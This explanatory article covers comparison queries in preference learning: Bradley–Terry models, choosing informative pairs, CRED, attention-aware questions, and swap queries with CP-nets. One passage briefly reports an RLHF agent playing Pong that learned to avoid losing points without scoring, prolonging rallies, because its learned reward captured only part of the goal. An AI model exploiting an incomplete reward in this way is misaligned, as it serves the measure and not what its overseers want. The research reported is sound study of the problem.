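# Comparison queries in interactive preference learning: pairwise, swap and richer question types

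## Asking people to compare options

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. The questions usually come from a computer program, which then has to recommend something, plan something or act on the person's behalf. Many of these programs show the person two or more things and ask which is better. Recommender systems use such questions to learn a customer's taste. Market researchers and health economists put them in surveys, where respondents choose between descriptions of products or treatments. In robotics, people watch a robot carry out a task in several ways and pick the movement they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning language models into assistants, people judge which of a model's answers is better, and those judgements guide the model's training.

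### Options, preferences and utility

An option is something a person compares with others, such as a flat to rent, a robot's path across a kitchen or a chatbot's reply. An attribute is a feature of an option that can take different values. A flat's attributes include its rent, its distance from work and whether it has a balcony. The number of possible options grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes can describe 1,024 different flats, which form 523,776 pairs, so no program can ask a person about every pair.

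A query is a question put to a person, together with the allowed answers. The answers are evidence about the person's preference relation, the list of which options they prefer to which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one option against another without implying that either is good. A person who strictly prefers A to B cannot also strictly prefer B to A. Theorists usually also want strict preference to be transitive, so a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

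Sometimes a person prefers neither option. They may be indifferent, meaning the two are equally good to them. Or the options may be incomparable, meaning the person has no ranking of them, as when someone cannot say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda. The two cases look alike to an observer, but a small change to one option can distinguish them. If the rent of one of two flats drops by ten euros, a person who was indifferent between them should now prefer that flat, while someone who could not compare them may still be unable to choose.

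A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. Researchers who train robots and language models call it reward. In the simplest version, u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. This works only if the preferences are transitive and the person can compare every pair of options. These utilities represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 3 are equivalent to 1, 2 and 500. Measuring how much better one option is than another requires further assumptions, some of which come from the model of noisy answers described below.

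### Why not ask for a score?

People can often recognise the better of two things without being able to quantify either. This is one problem with the obvious alternative to comparisons, which is to ask for a rating directly, such as how good a flat is from 1 to 10. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) gives the example of tuning a car's suspension. Ride comfort has no ready formula, but a passenger who has tried two settings can easily say which felt better.

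Another problem is that people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a 1-to-5 scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%, so a 4 from the first means something different from a 4 from the second. Annotators agreed modestly more when they judged pairs. Each one's rank correlation with the group's consensus was between 0.78 and 0.92 for pairs, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Their habits still differed when judging pairs, as some never declared a tie while one did so about a quarter of the time.

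One argument against asking only for comparisons is that it throws information away, since anyone who scores two flats 7 and 5 has also ranked them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly gave 100 people either a version asking for numbers or a version asking which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numeric answers into comparisons and counted mistakes.

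Shah and colleagues found that direct comparisons were more accurate than comparisons derived from numeric estimates in all seven tasks they tested. When people compared distances between cities directly, they were wrong 17% of the time, while comparisons derived from their estimates were wrong 46% of the time. For the areas of circles, the figures were 6% and 18%. Direct comparisons were also quicker. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting.

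However, five of those tasks had correct answers. The two closest to preference, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, did not, so the researchers counted disagreements between people instead. The gap was smaller on these two tasks: disagreement was 29% with comparisons and 31% with scores for taglines, and 22% and 27% for relevance. The experiment is good evidence that scoring adds noise, but weaker evidence of how much it adds on questions of taste.

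Comparisons also have a disadvantage, since each has only two possible answers while a score can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues worked out when lower noise makes up for this. Suppose a researcher spreads n answers evenly over d items, and the noise in each answer has standard deviation σ. For scores, the lowest achievable average squared error per item is dσ²/n. For comparisons, it is also proportional to dσ²/n, up to constants that depend on how far apart the items are. More data therefore helps both methods at the same rate, and the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both on a few items whose true values are known.

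Most later work favors comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, know of only one published paper that argues the opposite. But they show in simulations that a mixture of ratings and comparisons can beat either alone when the order of the top items matters most. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, explain why a mixture might help. Early on, a program that compares items at random will waste questions on pairs such as the two worst items, whose order reveals little about which items belong at the top. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings sort the items roughly, and comparisons then make the finer distinctions among the best ones.

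### The Bradley–Terry model

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. A learner therefore needs a rule connecting utilities to the chance of each answer, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two utilities. With a gap of 0, exp(0) is 1 and the probability of picking A is 1/2. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the person picks A about 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, exp(−3) is about 0.05, and the person picks A about 95% of the time.

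The smooth curve resolves an old puzzle about indifference. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker seems bound to call every neighbouring pair equal, yet the first and last cups are plainly different. Under the Bradley–Terry model, neighbouring cups differ slightly in utility, so the drinker chooses each almost equally often, and these small differences add up along the row.

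Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the model into modern RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and fitted a neural network whose predicted rewards, summed over each clip, best explained the choices. Researchers who train language models use the same formula with two replies to a prompt in place of two clips. In the plain model, the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap grows, but tired or distracted people make mistakes even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted chance of choosing the clip with the higher total reward is then about 91% for a gap of 3, and never exceeds 95%.

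Adding 100 to every utility leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, because (u(A) + 100) − (u(B) + 100) = u(A) − u(B). The probabilities therefore stay the same, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two sets of utilities. Researchers choose the constant by convention. Shah and colleagues make the utilities sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. The missing constant doesn't affect which flat is best, but it matters when the person might prefer to rent nothing, because comparisons among flats alone cannot show whether even the best one is worth having. Ratings can help with this. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item on the border between favourable and unfavourable.

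Stretching the utilities, however, does change the predictions. Doubling them all turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted share of choices for A from 73% to 88%. The model therefore links the size of a gap to how consistently people choose, and gaps estimated this way are only as reliable as its assumption about how people's answers vary. A person who answered with perfect consistency would reveal the order of the options but very little about the distances between them.

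### Choosing the next question

Learning is interactive when the learner picks each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) describes it as a series of rounds, each with one query and one answer.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a program has a person's ranking of 1,023 flats and needs to place a new flat in it. The program asks the person to compare the new flat with the middle one, discards the half of the list that the answer rules out, and repeats this with the rest. If every answer is correct, it finds the exact position after 10 questions. A program that had to fix its questions in advance would need all 1,023 comparisons, because only the comparison with the flat between two neighbouring positions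 can distinguish them.

Real learners get noisy answers and have to estimate utilities, so they work with degrees of belief. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on robots, starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises these probabilities after every answer. A candidate gains probability if it made the person's choice likely and loses some if it made that choice unlikely. The robot then looks for the query whose answer it expects to learn most from. Bıyık selects queries this way because a single comparison carries so little information.

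Good queries are hard to choose. Christiano and colleagues trained three copies of their reward model on different samples of the answers and asked people about the clips on which the copies disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Cercola and colleagues replace the disagreement rule with an explicit estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Bıyık found that a popular rule, designed to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, tended to select two movements so alike that people could hardly tell them apart. A rule that also accounted for the person's ability to answer produced questions that users rated as easier, and the robot learned faster from them.

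The timing of queries also matters, because a learner's behaviour changes during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, using simulated answers, the reward model captured only part of the goal. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Fresh queries about the agent's current behaviour would have exposed the problem.

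### Two ways to vary a comparison query

A designer can change which options appear in a query, and can separately change which answers the person may give.

The basic query is a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two options and chooses one. If the options differ in exactly one attribute, the comparison is a swap query. An example is a choice between two flats with the same rent and commute, only one of which has a balcony. Swap queries suit models such as CP-nets, which represent how the preferred value of one attribute depends on the values of others. When a query shows several options, the person can choose a favourite or put them in order. The first is a best-of-k choice, where k is the number of options shown, and the second is a ranking query. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to both.

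| Options shown | Simplest answer | Richer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Choose one (pairwise comparison) | Declare a tie; say how strong the preference is |
| Two that differ in one attribute | Choose one (swap query) | Declare a tie; say how strong the preference is |
| Three or more | Choose the best (best-of-k choice) | Put all of them, or the top few, in order (ranking query) |

The answers people are allowed to give affect what a system learns, even when the options stay the same. In Christiano and colleagues' study, people who watched two clips could prefer either one, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A preference counted fully for the chosen clip, and a tie counted half for each. The researchers discarded the "cannot compare" answers, so the system learned nothing from them. Bıyık also lets people move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one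 movement, but regards the slider as impractical for more than two options, so the choice of answer format depends partly on how many options people see.

The data need not take the same form as the question. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), annotators often rank more than two responses to a prompt, and developers then split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses becomes six pairwise comparisons. The learner can also choose the type of query as it goes, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats as part of the same problem as choosing which options to show.

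### Three measures of a query

The first measure is what the answers can distinguish. A feature of someone's preferences is identifiable from a given type of answer if enough answers of that type would determine it. Comparisons cannot identify a constant added to every utility, or the relation between two groups of options that no query connects. For example, if a program asks someone to compare flats in Leeds only with each other, and flats in York only with each other, no number of answers will put the flats in both cities on one scale.

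Query complexity is the number of queries needed to learn a preference, either exactly or to a stated accuracy. It depends on the goal. Someone who wants to rent one of five flats only needs to find the best one, which takes four pairwise comparisons if the answers are error-free. Ranking all five can take seven.

The last measure is cognitive burden, the effort a query takes from the person answering, which researchers gauge by time, eye movements, errors or reported difficulty. Reducing it can conflict with reducing the number of queries. Christiano and colleagues found that the system learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame of video. Very short clips also had a drawback, because people needed time to work out what was happening. The researchers settled on clips of one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer.

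## Choosing between two options

A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so each answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Some tasks therefore require a minimum number of comparisons, however well a program chooses them.

### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Suppose a program must find a person's full ranking of 10 flats, and the person never makes a mistake. Ten flats can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Even if every answer halves the number of orders still possible, 21 answers can distinguish only 2,097,152 orders, while 22 can distinguish 4,194,304. No method can therefore guarantee the full ranking with fewer than 22 comparisons. For n options, the lower bound is log2(n!), rounded up.

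| Options | Possible pairs | log2(n!), rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 |

If the person's preferences are transitive, a program can skip any pair that earlier answers already settle. For 10 flats, a good sorting method finishes in 22 comparisons. For some list lengths the minimum is slightly higher than the formula gives (12 options need 30 comparisons, not 29), but standard sorting methods stay close to it.

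To get near the minimum, a program has to ask questions that split the remaining orders roughly evenly, because it learns almost nothing from an answer it can already predict. Even a perfect sorting method would need 525 answers to rank 100 options, which is a lot to ask of someone looking for a flat.

### Preferences with a pattern

The sorting bound assumes that all orders are equally likely, but real preferences follow patterns. A person who likes cheap flats near the centre will probably not put an expensive flat in the suburbs at the top. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how many questions such a pattern can save.

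In one model, each option is a point in a space with d dimensions. For flats described only by rent and commuting time, d = 2. The person has an ideal point in this space, which the program doesn't know, and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

The line exactly midway between flats A and B divides the map in two, and a person whose ideal point is on A's side prefers A. From one comparison, the program therefore learns which side of one line the ideal point is on. The lines for all the pairs cut the map into cells, and everyone whose ideal point is in the same cell has the same ranking. Most of the n! orders have no cell, so nobody with this kind of preference could rank the flats in those orders.

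Jamieson and Nowak count the cells by adding one option at a time:

cells for n options = cells for n − 1 options + (n − 1) × cells for n − 1 options in a space with one dimension fewer

The count is 1 for a single option or a space with no dimensions. The nth option adds n − 1 new lines, one for each option already on the map, and the last part of the formula counts the cells that these lines split in two. For 10 flats, the formula gives 46 possible rankings if they lie along a line and 916 if they lie on a two-dimensional map, compared with 3.6 million unrestricted orders. For 100 flats on a two-dimensional map, it gives about 12 million. That is less than 2^24, so the minimum number of comparisons drops from 525 to 24. The number of cells grows like n^(2d), and the minimum number of comparisons grows like 2d × log2(n).

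An algorithm by Jamieson and Nowak comes within a constant factor of this minimum on average. It takes the options in random order and compares each new option with the earlier ones. The program asks the person about a pair only if the pair's line crosses the cell that must contain the ideal point. Otherwise, the earlier answers already determine which option the person prefers.

The cell shrinks quickly, so most lines miss it. Once the program has placed k options, the chance that a given new line crosses the cell is proportional to d/k². Each new option adds k lines, so the expected number of questions about it is proportional to d/k. Over all n options, the expected total is proportional to d log n. In simulations with 100 random points and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the program never asked more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

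Picking the pairs at random does far worse. To know the exact ranking, the program needs the answers for the lines that form the walls of the person's cell, and each cell has at least d walls. A random sample containing a fraction f of all pairs includes d particular pairs with a probability of about f^d. On a two-dimensional map, a 50% chance of including two particular pairs requires about 71% of all pairs, or 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs for 100 flats. Near certainty requires almost all of them. Planning a fixed list in advance doesn't help, because which walls matter depends on where the person's ideal point is, so it is better to choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. The disadvantage is smaller if the designer only wants a rough ranking, since a missing wall may leave just one pair of neighbours in doubt.

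Opticians can similarly find a good lens among millions of possible prescriptions by repeatedly asking "better or worse?", because they know how prescriptions relate to each other.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the program knows the map in advance and that the answers fit it perfectly. The d log n figure is also an average over all possible rankings. With two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the options produce a cell with n − 1 walls, and a person in that cell may have to answer n − 1 questions.

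Jamieson and Nowak also designed a version for people who make mistakes. The program compares two options, A and B, indirectly, because a person who is asked the same question again may repeat the same wrong answer. It picks other options that probably lie between A and B, asks the person to compare each one with A and with B, and takes a vote. This raises the number of questions to about d log² n, and the ranking is only approximately right.

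The researchers tested this version on 100 audio signals whose similarity people had already judged. The program requested 14.5% of the pairs with a two-dimensional map and 18.5% with a three-dimensional one. Its rankings differed from the human judgements on 31% and 29% of pairs, respectively. The maps themselves, which used all the data, differed on 23% and 21%. Most of the errors therefore came from assuming that the signals fit on such a map, rather than from requesting so few pairs. But the researchers had made the maps from the same similarity judgements, so the percentages of pairs requested don't include the judgements needed to make a map.

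Adaptive questions can also help without a map. In RLHF, developers commonly form pairs at random and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared this with a tournament that forms new pairs after every round, using 100 simulated items and noisy simulated judges. The tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce better estimates than the tournament's. The tournament is less convenient, though, because annotators have to finish one round before the program can prepare the next, whereas a developer can prepare all the random pairs in advance.

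### Which pair to ask about

The tournament scores each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the person will choose A. The score is highest when p is 50%, so the program asks about the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. A 50% prediction can arise for two reasons. The program may have too little information about what the person wants, in which case the answer will be informative. Or the person may find the two options equally good, in which case they will choose more or less at random.

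Volume removal, a popular selection rule in robotics, has the same problem. Each answer removes probability from the candidate utility functions under which that answer was unlikely, and the rule selects the question with the largest expected removal. For two options, the expected removal is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p), which is twice the tournament's score.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical options get the highest possible score under volume removal. Every candidate predicts a 50/50 choice between them, so p is 50%, but the answer reveals nothing. They argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the best-scoring question is so hard to find that software usually returned a different, more useful one.

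Nearly identical options are also hard to choose between. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. To split this range in half, the robot would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which only someone with perfect perception could do.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the greatest information gain:

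I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | utility)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the first option. H is 1 bit for a 50/50 choice, about 0.47 bits for a 90/10 choice and 0 for a certain one. H(answer) is the program's uncertainty about what the person will choose. E[H(answer | utility)] is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's utilities were known, averaged over the candidate utilities. This remaining uncertainty comes from the person's indecision, so learning more about the utilities can't remove it.

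For example, a program might have two equally likely hypotheses about someone looking for a flat: they care mostly about rent, or mostly about the commute. The table shows four questions the program could ask.

| Chance of choosing A if rent matters / if commute matters | H(answer) | E[H(answer given utility)] | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
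| 60% / 40% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 90% / 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 90% / 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.18 |

With the 50/50 question, both hypotheses predict a coin toss, so the gain is zero. With the 90/10 question, the program still gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen, but the person has a clear preference, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the same score. If the person chooses A in the 90/10 question, the program's confidence that rent matters most rises from 50% to 90%. With 60/40 questions, it would take six answers in a row favoring the same hypothesis to get past 90%.

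The 90/90 question is easy to answer but worthless, because both hypotheses predict the same answer. This happens whenever one option is better in every respect. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, where they taught a program which explanations of a Sudoku move people like. The existing method often showed two explanations where one was no better than the other on any measure, so the answer could be guessed in advance. Their method, MACHOP, rules out such pairs and varies the features that seem important or that it has rarely tested.

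In a study with 30 people, Foschini and colleagues compared the explanations each method had learned to produce with the shortest available explanation. After 10 questions, people usually preferred the shortest explanation to either method's. After 30 questions, they chose MACHOP's explanation over the shortest one 70.7% of the time, and the older method's 44.8% of the time. MACHOP differs from the older method in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of forbidding obvious pairs. Simulations tested that effect more directly, and forbidding obvious pairs significantly reduced errors in seven of the eight set-ups.

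### Can informative questions also be easy?

Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that questions can be both informative and easy to answer. Information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer from a question's score, so a program that maximises it tends to avoid questions the person would struggle with, even without a separate bonus for easy questions.

They tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people on a real robot arm that reached for a target. For each task, every participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which was which. After each question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two movements apart.

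Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in the two simulated tasks. At the end of those tasks, they watched one movement based on each learned reward function. On average they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05), so the robot had also learned more from the easier questions.

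The groups were small, and the comparison was with a rule known to produce nearly identical options. The advantage in ease looks smaller against random questions, since simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones. The method also relies on its model of how people choose. If the model wrongly predicts that a person will find a choice easy, the program will ask a hard question.

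The program is also limited to looking one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. The 2019 paper included a proof that this shortcut is nearly as good as the best sequence. A longer version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), drops the claim. The mathematical property behind the proof doesn't cover questions that depend on earlier answers, so the support for information gain comes from its performance in experiments.

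A program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer gives each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when every remaining question's cost exceeds its expected information gain. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that favoured pairs with one dominant difference, reasoning that people might find them easier to interpret. These pairs are similar to the single-attribute pairs of a swap query.

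Searching for a good question takes time as well. In one experiment in the 2020 paper, people waited about 45 seconds for the robot to produce each question, and several complained. To compare the two selection rules, the researchers prepared 500,000 random questions in advance and let the program choose among them. This is faster, but the program can ask only questions from that list.

### Creating better options

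Most random robot movements are bad at everything, so offering them as options rarely reveals the differences between two plausible sets of preferences. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that designs its options around those differences.

CRED samples candidate reward weights, which represent how much the person cares about each feature of a movement. It keeps the candidates that differ most from each other and works out the best movement for each one. If one candidate puts a high weight on short routes and another on avoiding grass, CRED produces a short route across the grass and a longer one around it. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of movements and selects the pair with the highest gain.

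Some scenes cannot reveal a difference between the two candidates. If there is no grass between the robot and its destination, both lead to the same route. CRED therefore also changes the scene, for example by replacing one road surface with another, moving the objects on a table or altering the wind. It repeats the search for the best pair in each scene it tries and uses the results to choose the next scene. This nested search requires a lot of computing.

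Tung and colleagues first tested CRED on 10 simulated users in each of three tasks. The correlation between the rewards it learned and the users' true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing a route. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in the landing task and within 10 in the table task. The delivery task needed around 16 questions because there were several kinds of terrain to tell apart. A rival method modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues, which followed the program's single best guess with some random variation, levelled off at a correlation of around 0.6.

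Removing either part of CRED, the scene changes or the sampling of candidates, made the program learn more slowly or end up less accurate. Choosing scenes at random was usually worse too, but in the delivery task, random movements in random scenes were competitive with CRED in simulation. These movements didn't have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features. People find such aimless movements harder to compare than a simulated user does.

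In one study, 25 people aged 20 to 39 each used CRED, the best-guess method and the random method on the table and delivery tasks, answering six questions per task with each method. The researchers told them to prefer that the robot avoid passing over electronics on the table and avoid asphalt on the delivery route. Participants then rated how easy the comparisons were and completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is.

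| Median result | CRED | Random movements and scenes | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with assigned rewards, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with assigned rewards, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its lead in accuracy over the random method in the table task. Learning this much from six answers is impressive, and the ease ratings are further evidence that informative questions don't have to be hard to answer. But the participants were acting out preferences the researchers had given them, and people's own, less tidy preferences may be harder to learn. The researchers also measured accuracy against exact weights, which the instructions conveyed only roughly. In the delivery task, for example,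 crossing asphalt counted two and a half times as heavily as crossing grass, but the researchers told participants only that they should avoid asphalt and that grass might use more energy.

Changing the scene also assumes that people want the same things everywhere. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), states this assumption explicitly. It implies that someone who accepts a detour around grass in an imaginary street would accept the same detour in a real one.

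### Asking about what a person overlooked

A program can need fewer questions if it starts with some idea of what the person wants. In simulations from the 2020 paper by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot was given one demonstration of a task and then asked 10 questions. Without the demonstration, it needed between 20 and 35 questions to learn as much, depending on the task. But with a robot arm that was hard to control, the program did worse after three demonstrations than after one, because poor demonstrations had led it to assign high probability to the wrong preferences.

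*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem that people demonstrate some features of a task more carefully than others. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee might keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person nearby. A program that treats the demonstrations as equally reliable for every feature will infer the wrong preference about distance from the person, and will use its first questions to correct the mistake.

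Their program sorts the features into three groups before the first question. An earlier method detects which features the teacher handled consistently and which they neglected, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The program keeps what it learned about the consistently handled features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the search for the greatest information gain finds pairs of movements that differ in those features.

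The program also tells the person what to look at. Before a question, it might explain that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and ask them to focus on that. To learn correctly from the answer, it needs a model of attention, so Merker and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))))

Here φᵢ(A) is the value of feature i in movement A, wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. Without an explanation, the program gives every feature the same positive β. With an explanation, it sets β to zero for every feature the explanation doesn't name, which assumes the person ignores those features. If two movements match on the named features, the program then predicts a 50/50 choice and an information gain of zero.

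Merker and colleagues ran simulations in two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. In every run, the simulated teacher had neglected one or two of the relevant features. They compared their starting point with the usual one, which takes the demonstrations at face value and also selects questions by information gain. Averaged over all 20 combinations of neglected features, the new starting point gave 13.0% better results after 5 questions and 11.3% better results after 10. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after 4 questions in one combination. However, if the program wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and has to recover it through more questions.

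In simulation, the explanations helped at first, but when the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. A simulated person who looks only at the distance to the laptop reveals nothing about how to balance that distance against keeping the mug upright. As the program became more certain about the laptop feature, it gave that feature too much weight relative to the others.

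The researchers then tested both ideas on 12 people, using the coffee scene. Each participant tried the old and new starting points, both with and without explanations. In each of these four conditions, they answered 10 questions about a robot that had learned little about the laptop and 10 about one that had learned little about the nearby person. As in the CRED study, the researchers told participants what the robot should do.

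The new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both). They worked about equally well alone, and using both gave the best results. These results are a best case because the demonstrations were simulated and the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features. The study didn't test what happens when a real teacher's demonstrations lead to a wrong diagnosis.

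Participants found the questions easier when they came with explanations (p = 0.002). Their workload score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 17 with explanations and 25 without. The new starting point had no significant effect on either measure. This is compatible with the 2019 study by Bıyık and colleagues, in which participants compared information gain with volume removal. Here every question came from information gain, and further improving the program's choice of pairs made no noticeable difference to participants.

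Merker and colleagues also compared the workload scores with those of 12 other people, who had corrected a robot by physically moving its arm. Answering questions took far less physical effort (3.8 compared with 31.7). The difference in overall workload (17.4 compared with 24.2) was not statistically significant, but the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference because the groups were made up of different people and had only 12 each.

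Explanations made the task easier, but when participants ranked the four versions, they showed no significant preference for having them. Some liked knowing what the robot was unsure about. One was uncertain how much to prioritize the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features personally. A person told to focus on the laptop still sees the other differences between the two movements and has to ignore them, whereas a swap query removes those differences from the options.

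## Comparing options that differ in one attribute

A swap query is a pairwise comparison of two options that differ in exactly one attribute. *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) uses this definition, and computer scientists also call such a pair a flip. Only a small share of all pairs are swaps. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of the 1,024 possible flats differs from ten others in exactly one attribute. That makes 5,120 swaps among 523,776 pairs, or about 1%.

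The word "swap" has other meanings in preference learning. Researchers sometimes show the same two chatbot answers in the opposite order, to check whether people favour whichever comes first. In work on rankings, a swap can mean exchanging two neighbours in a list, so that A, B, C becomes B, A, C, and the two may differ in any number of attributes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, exchange the chosen and rejected response in every pair a person judged. This creates data from a fictitious person with the opposite tastes, and they use both sets of data to train a model of individual preferences.

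### All else equal

In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") preference. It covers one pair of tables for each combination of the other attributes, and in a swap query the user compares the two tables in one of those pairs.

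The value a person prefers for one attribute can depend on the value of another. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records these dependences in a graph and a set of tables. In the graph, an arrow runs from one attribute, called the parent, to another if the parent's value affects which value the person prefers for the other. Each attribute has a table that lists the preferred value for every combination of its parents' values.

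In Koriche and Zanuttini's example, a robopsychologist called Susan has little time to change before evening ceremonies, so her household robot chooses an outfit for her from whatever is clean. An outfit has six attributes (coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt and shoes), each with two possible values. Susan cares about three of these attributes.

| Attribute | Situation | Susan prefers |
|---|---|---|
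| Jacket | Any | Black |
| Trousers | Any | Black |
| Shirt | Black jacket, black trousers | Red |
| Shirt | White jacket, white trousers | Red |
| Shirt | Black jacket, white trousers | White |
| Shirt | White jacket, black trousers | White |

A red shirt goes better with a jacket and trousers of the same colour because it brightens up the suit, but if their colours differ, a white shirt is better because it looks more sober. The choice of shirt depends on both garments, so the graph has an arrow from each of them to the shirt.

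These six rules are much shorter than a list of answers for every swap. The six attributes make 64 outfits and 192 swaps. The jacket rule covers 32 swaps, one for each combination of the other five attributes. The trousers rule covers another 32, and each shirt rule covers eight. The remaining 96 swaps change the coat, hat or shoes, and Susan has no preference about those.

### Chains of improving swaps

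Without the coat, hat and shoes, there are eight outfits and 28 pairs. Twelve of those pairs are swaps, which the robot can compare directly from the rules. It can compare other pairs by linking swaps. An improving swap changes one attribute to the value the person prefers in that situation. One option dominates another if a chain of improving swaps leads from the second to the first.

For example, suppose the robot starts with a white jacket, black trousers and a red shirt. The jacket and trousers don't match, so changing the shirt to white is an improvement, and so is then changing the jacket to black. Because preferences are transitive, Susan must prefer the final outfit (black jacket, black trousers, white shirt) to the first one, even though they differ in two attributes and nobody asked her to compare them.

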